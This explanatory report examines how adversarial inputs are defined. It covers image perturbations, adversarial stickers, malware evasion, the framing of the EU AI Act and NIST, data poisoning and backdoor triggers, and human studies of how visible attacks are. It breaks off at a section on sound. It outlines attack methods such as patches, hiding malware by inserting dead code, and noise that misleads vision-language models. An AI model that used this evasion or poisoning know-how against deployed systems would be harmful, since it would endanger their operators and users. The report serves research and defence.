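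In the latest contribution to the debate, a 2026 paper at a major machine learning conference, Rando and colleagues still treat robustness within a norm ball as a useful toy problem. They call such robustness necessary but not sufficient, and say that the problem remains largely unsolved. They argue that researchers who can't solve a problem this well defined have little hope with language models, where attackers may write whatever they like. They also ask researchers to state in each paper whether it is about real security or scientific understanding, a request close to one Gilmer and colleagues had made. The two sides now mostly disagree about how much effort the toy problem deserves.

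### Turning and shifting a picture

A norm compares two images pixel by pixel, so the distance it gives can be huge even when the change hardly matters. For example, if a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The pattern looks the same to a person, but the change is the largest possible under any of the common norms.

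Engstrom and colleagues replaced the norm ball with the set of images made by rotating the original by up to 30 degrees and shifting it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of its width or height. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image, and counted the classifier as wrong if it misclassified any of them.

| Images | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
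|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Gradients were little help here, although they make norm balls easy to search. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shifts vary, so an attacker who follows the gradient uphill from a random starting point often gets stuck on a minor peak. Trying every combination worked far better and was feasible because there are only three settings. Training against pixel changes did not protect networks against rotations, and combining the two kinds of attack reduced accuracy further.

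All of these images fit the handbook's definition. Any rotated image can be written as x + δ, however large δ is, and the classifier fails on it. Requiring δ to have a small norm would exclude a one-pixel shift but admit noise that no camera is likely to produce.

### Stickers and altered scenes

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made no attempt to hide their change. They printed a round, brightly coloured sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. Before they added the sticker, the network VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence; afterwards, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

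The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is the patch and m is a mask, equal to 1 at the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The mask limits the area of the change, but within that area the pixels can take any value. To design the sticker, Brown and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of "toaster" over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles. The result works in scenes that the attacker has never seen, and anyone can download and print it.

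They point out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who do notice the sticker may take it for art. A large change can also be hard to notice. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) put no limit on how much the pixels in a patch may change, but they place the patch where the picture's texture hides it.

The sticker fits the handbook's definition because the network fails: it answers "toaster" when the scene contains no toaster. If someone put a real toaster on the table, the pixels would change just as drastically, but "toaster" would be a reasonable answer. The requirement that the system fail separates the two cases, which a limit on the size of the change would not do.

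Changes of lighting, pose or background can also alter an image's pixels greatly without changing its content. Dimming a lamp alters almost every pixel in a photograph of a chair. Inverting an image of a digit from white on black to black on white leaves the digit legible, but Gilmer and colleagues note that it would fool a classifier trained without such images. They also cite work in which moving one object around in the background caused a detector to miss or mislabel others.

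*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attempts to replace the norm with distances learned from data to reflect what people perceive. Gilmer and colleagues consider this circular because some of the best measures of similarity are themselves deep networks, the kind of system being tested. In the short term, they prefer to collect families of changes that preserve content, train on some of them and test on the rest. This doesn't require a single measure of distance, but a good result covers only the families that researchers thought to include.

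Most of these altered scenes clearly fit the handbook's wording, because the input changes and the system gets it wrong. It is less clear whether the knocked-over stop sign fits. A classifier that detects no upright sign is correct, yet the car may drive into the junction without stopping. The handbook's mention of a dangerous state seems to cover this case, but only if knocking over the sign counts as perturbing the car's observations. The vandal changed the street, and the camera recorded the change accurately. If changing the street is enough, a tree that falls across the road is also an adversarial input whenever a car hits it.

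### Programs that must still run

An attacker can set each pixel of a digital image directly. But when the input is a program, a detector computes a list of numbers, called features, from it, and an attacker generally cannot turn an altered list back into a working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the actual objects.

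In place of a budget, they ask anyone who designs an attack to specify:

- which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it
- what the program must still do afterwards, and which tests check this
- what would make the result look genuine to a person who inspects it
- which automatic clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, it has to survive

Meeting these conditions has side effects. Suppose a detector treats a call to some system function as a sign that an app is harmless. An attacker who adds that call also has to add the values the function needs and the components it depends on, and these switch on other features that the detector checks. If δ is the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η. The side effects can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

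Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack exists only if some change in feature space succeeds while respecting the known constraints on features. The converse also requires that the attacker be able to turn every permitted change of features into a working object, which is realistic for digital images but rarely for programs. This difficulty with programs limits the argument that norm balls are a minimal test, because a malware detector might fail only on combinations of features that no working program has.

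In their experiments, the norm was misleading in the opposite direction. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector of malicious Android apps, using about 170,000 apps and assuming full knowledge of the detector. The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true but that analysis tools struggle to rule out. The copied code never ran, so the malware behaved as before. Excluding apps that crashed their tool, they produced an undetected version of every malicious app that DREBIN had caught, usually in under 100 seconds.

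They did the same to Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Sec-SVM is more robust when judged by the number of changed features. But copying more code takes the attacker little extra effort, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and structure from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that norms overestimated its robustness. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) likewise treats constraints on the programs themselves as the accurate way to represent the threat. *2021 attacks that matter* (2021), a set of slides from Nicholas Carlini's website, states that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter".

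The handbook lists malware detection among the targets of adversarial attacks, but its phrase "input features" suits malware poorly because, read literally, it includes lists of features that no program could produce. The requirement that the system fail works better. If an alteration makes the malware harmless, a detector that lets it through has classified it correctly, so the altered program is not an adversarial input.

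## Whether there must be an attacker

A self-driving car's camera records the same scene whether a vandal or a storm knocked over the stop sign. The handbook's definition treats the two cases alike because it is based on what a perturbation does to the system, regardless of why it happened. Several other definitions would count only the vandalism as adversarial.

### Definitions with and without intent

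OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit on the size of the change but kept the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an input modified slightly in a way "intended to cause a machine learning classifier to misclassify it". This definition requires intent but doesn't require an enemy, so it covers a researcher who attacks her own network.

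Read literally, both wordings include failed attacks, since an input designed to cause a mistake may not cause one. Kurakin and his co-authors probably didn't mean to include these, because they go on to say that the classifier still makes a mistake. The handbook's definition instead requires a failure or a dangerous state, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined adversarial examples in its 2023 edition as modified testing samples that "induce misclassification" once a model is in use (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). The next edition changed this to "misclassification or misbehavior" (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The addition covers systems that write text or take actions, and so have no label to get wrong. The definition is still narrower than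 the handbook's "dangerous state", which includes cases like the sunlit thermostat, where the house froze even though the program didn't misbehave.

Neither glossary entry mentions an attacker, though both editions limit their scope to attacks. The earlier edition excludes design flaws and biased data because they "are not intentional attacks", and the later one excludes flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use". A reader who reads only the glossary entry therefore gets a broader definition than one who reads the whole document.

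Writers on safety tend to leave the attacker out of their definitions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, introduces adversarial examples as "a particularly challenging type of input to machine learning systems" and is concerned with preventing the system failures they cause.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the cause of a failure decides which rule applies. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies"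 in the system or its surroundings.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this as a division by intent, with accidents under "robustness" and deliberate acts under "cybersecurity". They call the division artificial because the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act covers both. The two laws' different meanings of "cybersecurity" could matter in practice, because a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. Nolte and colleagues also show that the EU's 2019 expert guidelines listed resilience to attack under technical robustness, and that the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act.

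Article 15 binds providers, broadly the companies and public bodies that develop high-risk systems and put them into use or on the market. It doesn't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as education, employment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as a medical device

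Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write the Act's requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Providers also lack most of the technical standards that describe how to comply. The European standards bodies had finished only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

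### Faults, stickers and unaltered photographs

A few awkward cases show how far the definitions diverge when taken literally:

| Case | Handbook | OpenAI | NIST glossary, 2025 | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker sends a false reading and the system fails | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A faulty sensor or random noise produces the same values | yes | no | yes | no |
| Someone leaves the toaster sticker in view by chance | yes | unclear | yes | unclear |
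| A classifier misreads an unaltered photograph | no | no | no | no |
| An attacker alters an input but the system copes | no | yes | no | yes |

If a worn-out sensor reports a blood sugar level far above the true one, an AI-controlled insulin pump delivers too much insulin. It would do the same if an attacker sent that number at the same moment. Neither the pump nor an engineer who examines only the pump and its input can detect intent, because intent is a fact about where the number came from. The AI Act would cover the fault in paragraph 4 and the attack in paragraph 5, though the patient receives the same overdose.

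The toaster sticker is harder to classify. Suppose a student puts one on her laptop because she likes the colours, and a camera in a café mistakes the laptop for a toaster. The sticker's designer meant it to cause mistakes, but nobody put it on the laptop to fool the camera. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on whether "input" means the sticker or the whole picture. Paragraph 5 of Article 15 begins with attempts by third parties, and the student wasn't attempting to interfere with the system, so paragraph 4 seems the better fit.

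The term "adversarial" has also been applied to photographs that nobody altered. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents ImageNet-A, a test set of ordinary photographs that many classifiers get wrong. The images were chosen by "adversarial filtration", which means keeping the ones that existing classifiers misclassify. A companion set, ImageNet-O, shows things that belong to none of the classes in the training data, such as verdigris, the green coating on old copper. A good classifier should respond to these images with low confidence.

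Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused many of the errors on ImageNet-A. They tested this with object detection, which locates an object before naming it. A detector built on the classifier EfficientNet-B7 was right on 53.95% of the images, better than any earlier classifier trained on ImageNet. Many of these photographs are therefore hard for a fairly ordinary reason, and "adversarial" describes how the dataset's creators chose them more than what they show.

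An earlier paper, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), gives "natural adversarial image" a narrower meaning. A misread photograph x′ qualifies if an imperceptible change η′ would correct the mistake:

f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′ + η′) = y

Here f is the classifier and y the correct label. The search starts from a misclassified image and looks for a nearby image that the classifier gets right, the reverse of the usual order. A misread photograph can therefore be an adversarial example of a slightly different picture, even if nobody took that picture. A photograph misread because of a cluttered background may not qualify if only a large change would correct the answer. But undefended networks change their answers so easily that the definition may cover most of their mistakes.

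None of the definitions in the table covers an unaltered photograph that a camera supplies by chance. If an attacker looks for such photographs and submits them, as in the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the opening words of Article 15(5) seem to apply, because the attacker is exploiting a weakness to change the system's output. The handbook's definition still doesn't apply, because nobody has perturbed the photograph.

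### The worst case and the average case

The word "adversary" can refer to a real person or to a search for the worst input in a set. Goodfellow and colleagues use it in the second sense when they define adversarial examples by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The intention is the researcher's, and the fast gradient sign method works the same whether a criminal or the network's own developer runs it. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, do something similar with "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. They call this a very strong assumption, but use it mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

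The two ways of measuring error differ in how they choose the perturbation:

Average-case error = Pr[h(x + δ) ≠ y], with δ drawn at random from the perturbation set

Worst-case error = Pr[h(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in the perturbation set]

If every input has 1,000 possible perturbations and exactly one of them causes a mistake, the average-case error is 0.1% and the worst-case error is 100%.

A guide to robustness from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes a typical average-case test. A system sorts reports into true and false ones, and an engineer tests it by randomly replacing 5% of the words in each report. For a 200-word report, there are about 22 million billion ways to choose the ten words, before counting the possible replacements, so a million random trials would cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The test gives a fair estimate of how often careless wording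 will mislead the system, but it is much less informative about what happens when someone who wants a true report dismissed chooses the ten words deliberately. The guide treats protection against such attacks as a cybersecurity task.

### Errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use experiments and theory to argue that image classifiers' mistakes on adversarial examples and on randomly corrupted images come from the same underlying phenomenon. If they are right, attacks and accidents involving these classifiers stem from the same weakness, and there is less reason to define them separately.

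This seems to contradict Szegedy and colleagues, who found that tiny adversarial distortions did far more damage than heavy noise. The geometry of images with many pixels explains how both can be true.

If a classifier's mistakes begin at a flat boundary an l-2 distance of 0.7 from a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, an attacker who aims straight at the boundary needs a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.7. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every pixel has a typical length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, twelve times the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. In the direction that leads straight across it, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3. The noise causes a mistake only if it exceeds 0.7 in that direction, or about 2.33 standard deviations, which happens roughly 1% of the time.

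The same reasoning works in reverse. If the error rate at this noise level is 1%, a flat boundary must be about 0.7 away. If the boundary isn't flat, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still guarantees that at least half of the noisy images lie within about 0.7 of a mistake. For most of them to be more than 1.4 away, the error rate under noise would have to fall below about 1.5 in a million. An error rate as low as 1% on noisy images therefore guarantees that many of them have adversarial examples nearby. The result of Diochnos and colleagues for strings of bits has the same form.

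On this account, random noise sometimes lands in the same error region that an attacker deliberately searches for. Ford and colleagues conclude that better resistance to attack should go together with better performance on corrupted images, and recommend that people who propose defences also test them on realistic corruptions. However, the calculation covers only one kind of noise and one norm. Engstrom and colleagues found that training networks against pixel changes did not protect them against rotation, so a defence against one kind of change may do nothing against another.

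### Accidents and attacks

The same weakness poses a different risk when someone is trying to exploit it. To assess the risk of accidents, a safety engineer estimates how often each fault occurs. If the insulin pump has two sensors that fail independently, and each is dangerously wrong in one reading out of 1,000, both will be wrong together only once in a million readings. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 recommends this kind of redundancy. But an attacker who can reach both sensors will falsify both, so the one-in-a-million estimate no longer applies.

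A second classifier is an even weaker backup, because altered images that fool one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar data do not fail independently, at least when somebody is looking for inputs that fool them.

A security engineer therefore assumes the worst input that an attacker could supply, and asks who could supply it and what they would gain. Assuming the worst can exaggerate the danger, because a harmful reading that no fault produces and no outsider can inject is only a theoretical problem. Some protections work whether or not there is an attacker. AESIA notes that an AI-controlled insulin pump must keep to the manufacturer's recommended doses, and a hard limit on the dose applies whatever made the reading wrong.

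The handbook's remark about the blurred line between safety and security applies here. *Safety and Robustness* adds that protecting the world from a system also means protecting the system from the world. Anyone doing this has to list the inputs that would cause harm before knowing who or what will produce them, so a definition that doesn't require intent is more useful to them.

A definition that doesn't require an attacker can be too broad. Nolte and colleagues mention that when a hospital replaces an X-ray machine, the new images look slightly different and a classifier may start to make mistakes. Read literally, the handbook's definition counts every misread X-ray as an adversarial input, even though nobody attacked the classifier or searched for its worst case. The handbook has a separate entry for failures of this kind, "distributional shift", so the two are presumably meant to be distinct.

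Intent probably fits better in the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An engineer can then use one definition for the harmful inputs and say separately whether they will arise by chance or be chosen by a person. Courts and regulators, however, have to assign responsibility, so it matters a great deal to them who sent the reading.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

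An adversarial input reaches a system that has already been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by adding or altering examples in the training data, and need not touch the input on which the system later fails. Someone who adds mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data, for example, can later get ordinary spam delivered. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The AI Act also lists data poisoning and tampering with ready-made components used in training separately from adversarial examples.

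A backdoor combines the two. The attacker might add a small white square to some training images of stop signs and change their labels to "speed limit". The network learns to associate the square with "speed limit" and otherwise works normally. Later, the attacker puts a white square on a real stop sign, and the network misreads it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

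To state the difference in symbols, let h be a classifier trained on clean data and h* the same classifier trained on data that the attacker has altered. Let x be an ordinary input and t the trigger, which here is the white square.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | after training | h(x) is right, h(x + δ) is wrong |
| Data poisoning | during training | h(x) is right, h*(x) is wrong |
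| Backdoor | both | h*(x) and h(x + t) are right, h*(x + t) is wrong |

The trigger is a borderline case. It meets the definition of an adversarial input at the moment of failure, since someone changes what the system observes and the system fails. It also meets NIST's 2025 definition, as a modified sample that induces misclassification. But the handbook describes backdoors under data poisoning, which makes sense if attacks are classified by where the weakness came from. An attacker using an ordinary adversarial input finds a weakness that training left behind, while a backdoor attacker creates one. The toaster sticker may look as odd on a sign as the white square, but it can fool networks that its designer never touched.

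Triggers can also turn up by accident. Vassilev and colleagues note in the 2023 edition that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will become suspicious, but a scrap of white paper might still stick to a stop sign in the rain. The attacker planned for failures of this kind but had no part in this one. The wet paper is therefore an adversarial input under the handbook's definition, but it is unclear whether it is one under a definition based on intent.

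At that point, the origin of the weakness matters more to an engineer because it determines the repair. Retraining the network from scratch on clean data would remove the backdoor but not its weakness to ordinary adversarial inputs, which also arises when networks are trained on clean data.

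## Whether people can see the change

The handbook notes that perturbations are sometimes imperceptible to humans, but doesn't specify what a person would fail to notice. Researchers use "imperceptible" for three different claims, each of which needs its own test. The names below come from Gilmer and colleagues' levels of attacker freedom.

| Claim | Test | Result if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
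| Indistinguishable: nobody can tell the original and the altered version apart | Show both side by side and ask which is altered | 50% correct |
| Non-suspicious: nobody who sees only the altered version would suspect it | Show single images, some of them altered, and ask about each | People call altered and unaltered images "altered" equally often |
| Content-preserving: the altered version still means the same | Ask people to label it | The labels match those of the original |

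An image that nobody can tell from the original nearly always passes the other two tests as well, because it arouses no suspicion and keeps its meaning. An image can pass those two tests, however, and still look different from the original. Anyone can spot the toaster sticker by comparing photographs taken with and without it, though a visitor who takes it for art suspects nothing. A 3 redrawn as a neat 5 looks like any other 5, but its meaning has changed.

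### Scoring human observers

People who see no difference between two images have to guess, and they guess right half the time. In a labelling test with ten labels, a guess is right 10% of the time, but it is more useful to compare people's answers with the labels people give to unaltered images, since they may get some of those wrong too.

Judgements of single images are harder to score, because they depend on how readily people suspect something. A viewer who calls every image altered catches all the altered ones, and a viewer who calls none of them altered catches nothing, but neither has shown any ability to see the change. A study therefore has to report the hit rate, which is the share of altered images that people call altered, together with the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that they call altered. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception,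 combines the two:

Sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A viewer with 84% hits and 50% false alarms has a sensitivity of about 1. So does a viewer with 50% hits and 16% false alarms, who detects changes equally well but is less willing to call an image altered. A sensitivity of 0 means the viewer can't tell altered images from unaltered ones.

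People who know that some images are altered look for flaws they would otherwise ignore, and they find more the longer they look. Viewers in all the picture studies described below were told what to look for, so these studies probably overstate how often people would notice the same changes while scrolling through a news feed.

Researchers can also easily conclude from too few trials that nobody can see a change. Suppose a viewer can pick the altered image from a pair 60% of the time, and a researcher tests her on 20 pairs. By the usual standard of statistical significance, she needs at least 15 right answers to show that she isn't guessing. She will get that many only about 13% of the time, even though she can see a difference.

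### Norms and perceptual measures

Norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. In *Mean Squared Error: Love It or Leave It?*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered one photograph in several ways, keeping each version at almost the same l-2 distance from the original. The version with a small shift in brightness still looked fine, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions were visibly damaged.

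Two perturbations of the same size can change a picture in very different ways. Take a row of four pixels that form faint stripes, with the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Adding 0.1 to every pixel makes the stripes slightly brighter. Adding 0.1 to the dark pixels and subtracting 0.1 from the light ones turns the whole row a uniform grey. Both perturbations are the same size under every norm in this report's earlier examples (0.1 by l-infinity, 0.2 by l-2 and 4 by l-0). Norms don't depend on the signs of the changes or how the changes relate to the picture, which here determine whether the stripes remain.

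SSIM, the structural similarity index, was designed by Wang, Bovik and two colleagues to take the pattern into account. It compares small windows of two images and averages the results. For one window, the formula is:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

Here μ and μ′ are the window's mean brightness in the original and altered images, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and s is the covariance, which is high if the same pixels are bright in both. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. With the usual constants (0.0001 and 0.0009), the brighter stripes score 0.98 and the uniform grey scores 0.08.

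Under the l-2 norm, an image of a digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are 3.21 apart. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.25, the budget Goodfellow and colleagues had used for such digits, would move it 0.25 × √784 = 7.0, although people can still read digits altered that much. The l-infinity norm correctly puts the noisy 7 closer to the original, at 0.25, than the 9, at 0.996. But Tramèr and colleagues later showed that alterations within an l-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4 can change which digit people see.

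In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found that people could tell some altered handwritten digits and small photographs from the originals, even when the changes stayed within common budgets. A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, and the shifted stripes in the section on size show that images can look alike even when the norm isn't small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) drops the norm and uses human judgements to guide the search for an altered image, which matches human sight but is slow.

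LPIPS, a newer measure, feeds both images to a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Its designers adjusted the weights of the comparison to match people's judgements of which of two distorted images is closer to an original. Lower scores mean greater similarity. Like SSIM, LPIPS has no score at which a change becomes invisible.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, are unusually careful about this. They built a collection of 216,000 images with perturbations meant to fool software that detects AI-generated pictures, and measured how far each altered image was from its original:

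| l-infinity budget | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

They write that a low LPIPS score supports the claim that measured distortion is lower, but not that the change is imperceptible, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible even at 8/255. That seems right, since they report no test with human viewers.

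### Changes of colour and content

Attacks that aren't limited by a norm often rely on the claim that their changes look natural. An attack might repaint a wall, because walls come in many colours. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people, who gave about 34,600 ratings. Three of the attacks change colours, and three redraw parts of the picture using diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

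Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images were assigned at random, so a viewer might not see both versions of a picture. This tests whether the altered images are non-suspicious, which requires only that they look as real as the real images from the same collection. Fazlija and colleagues use this comparison because many of those real images are old, badly lit or low in resolution.

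They used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The test starts by assuming that people can tell the two groups apart. An attack passes only if the data show that the groups' average ratings differ by less than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.2 points. None of the six attacks passed.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
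|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The smallest gap here is more than five times the equivalence margin, which leaves little doubt that people can see a difference. Failing the equivalence test wouldn't prove this by itself, since a very small study would fail it too.

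NCF, the attack that fooled the classifier most often, was also the easiest to see. It recolours whole scenes, sometimes in unrealistic reds, while AdvPP mostly sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds. AdvPP made people less sure of the real photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59. People also took about 23 minutes to finish the AdvPP task, compared with 18 or 19 minutes in the first four experiments. The subtle alterations apparently made them study every image more closely.

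Two features of the study made detection more likely. Viewers first had to pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs, so those who took part were attentive and had some training. The classifier had also been trained to resist small perturbations, which may have forced the attacks to change images more than they would need to against an ordinary classifier.

Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the viewers. Combined into one score, they ranked NCF best of the six. TOPIQ, which agreed best with people, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with their ratings of individual images. The AI model GPT-4o did somewhat better as a rough screen, giving negative ratings to 95% of NCF's images but only 29% of AdvPP's.

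### Faint noise

Studies have found very different rates at which people detect norm-bounded noise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which adds noise to a picture so that an AI model describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. With an l-infinity budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 97% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Viewers saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order and marked each as "perturbed" or "clean".

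In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) asked eight people a similar question about single images from four attacks. Their own attack, LTA, edits a compressed version of the picture and then expands it, with a penalty for pixels that change by more than 16/255. The last column below gives the result of the sensitivity formula for each study's average rates.

| Attack | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
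|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, budget 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.20 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 |
| LTA | 81.0% | 8.5% | 2.25 |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 |

People had a hit rate about twice as high for LTA as for M-Attack-V2 at 16/255. The two are much closer in sensitivity, because the people who judged M-Attack-V2 hardly ever called a clean image altered. Zhao and colleagues stress that people looking for altered images missed 58% of them. This is fair evidence that the images often avoid suspicion, but the noise is still visible, since people called altered images "perturbed" 21 times as often as clean ones.

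Viewers judged 57% of DiffAttack's images to be original, compared with 91.5% of the clean images. People who couldn't see the changes at all would have judged both sets original equally often, so 91.5% is a better baseline than the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the chance level. Shaar and colleagues treat the study as only a directional signal because of its size.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks by showing ten people 40 images, ten from each attack. They told the viewers that exactly half the images were altered, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. The viewers picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, 30% of the M-Attack images and 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images. Because each viewer had to pick half the images, these figures had to average 50%. They can rank the attacks but don't measure how visible any of them is.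 If the other three attacks had been cruder, viewers would have picked fewer of the M-Attack-V2 images, even with no change to those images.

In a larger survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people about bird photographs altered at four budgets. People mostly missed the alterations at 1/255 and 2/255, but noticed them more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

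That is about three times the hit rate of M-Attack-V2 at the same budget. The survey's design probably explains some of the difference. People first saw an unaltered image beside one altered at 8/255, so they knew what the noise looked like. They then judged five versions of each of ten birds, four of them altered, and could compare a noisy bird with a cleaner version they had seen earlier. The attacks and pictures also differed, and the same amount of noise is easier to see against a clear sky than in foliage.

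DiffAttack shows that an attack's target can greatly affect how visible the attack is. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, which aimed it at ordinary classifiers, it was the hardest of the four attacks to spot. In the SCOOTER study, where it had to fool a hardened classifier, people gave its images an average rating of −1.39. The visibility of an attack or a budget is therefore not fixed.

Such differences matter to people who add noise to their own pictures. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, alter photographs and paintings so that image generators can't learn a person's face or an artist's style from them. A protected portrait still has to look good when its owner shares it. Xu and colleagues reject the noise limits of about 25/255 and 32/255 in earlier work as too easy to see, and call noise at 4/255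 imperceptible. People in the bird survey noticed the noise at that limit more often than not.

### A patch without a limit

A side-by-side test by Dutta and Zhang provides the clearest evidence against using a norm to predict what people see. They showed 28 people, all with a background in machine learning, 20 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one altered. Every alteration was confined to a square covering 14% of the image. In half of the pairs, no pixel in the square could change by more than 16/255, and viewers identified the altered picture 94.5% of the time. In the other half, Dutta and Zhang's own attack could change the pixels in the square by any amount, and viewers identified the altered picture 4.2% of the time.

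Besides texture, their attack takes into account how much each part of the picture matters to the classifier. It then makes the largest changes where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot. It keeps each pixel's basic colour and alters mainly brightness and saturation, since people are less sensitive to changes in those.

The 4.2% isn't comparable with the 50% that guessing would produce in a forced choice, because viewers could also answer "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". A viewer who faintly suspected the left-hand picture could answer "both look clean" and be counted as having missed it. The study shows that people rarely felt sure enough to name the altered picture. Dutta and Zhang would have had to make viewers pick one to show that the two versions are indistinguishable.

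### Sound hidden under louder sound

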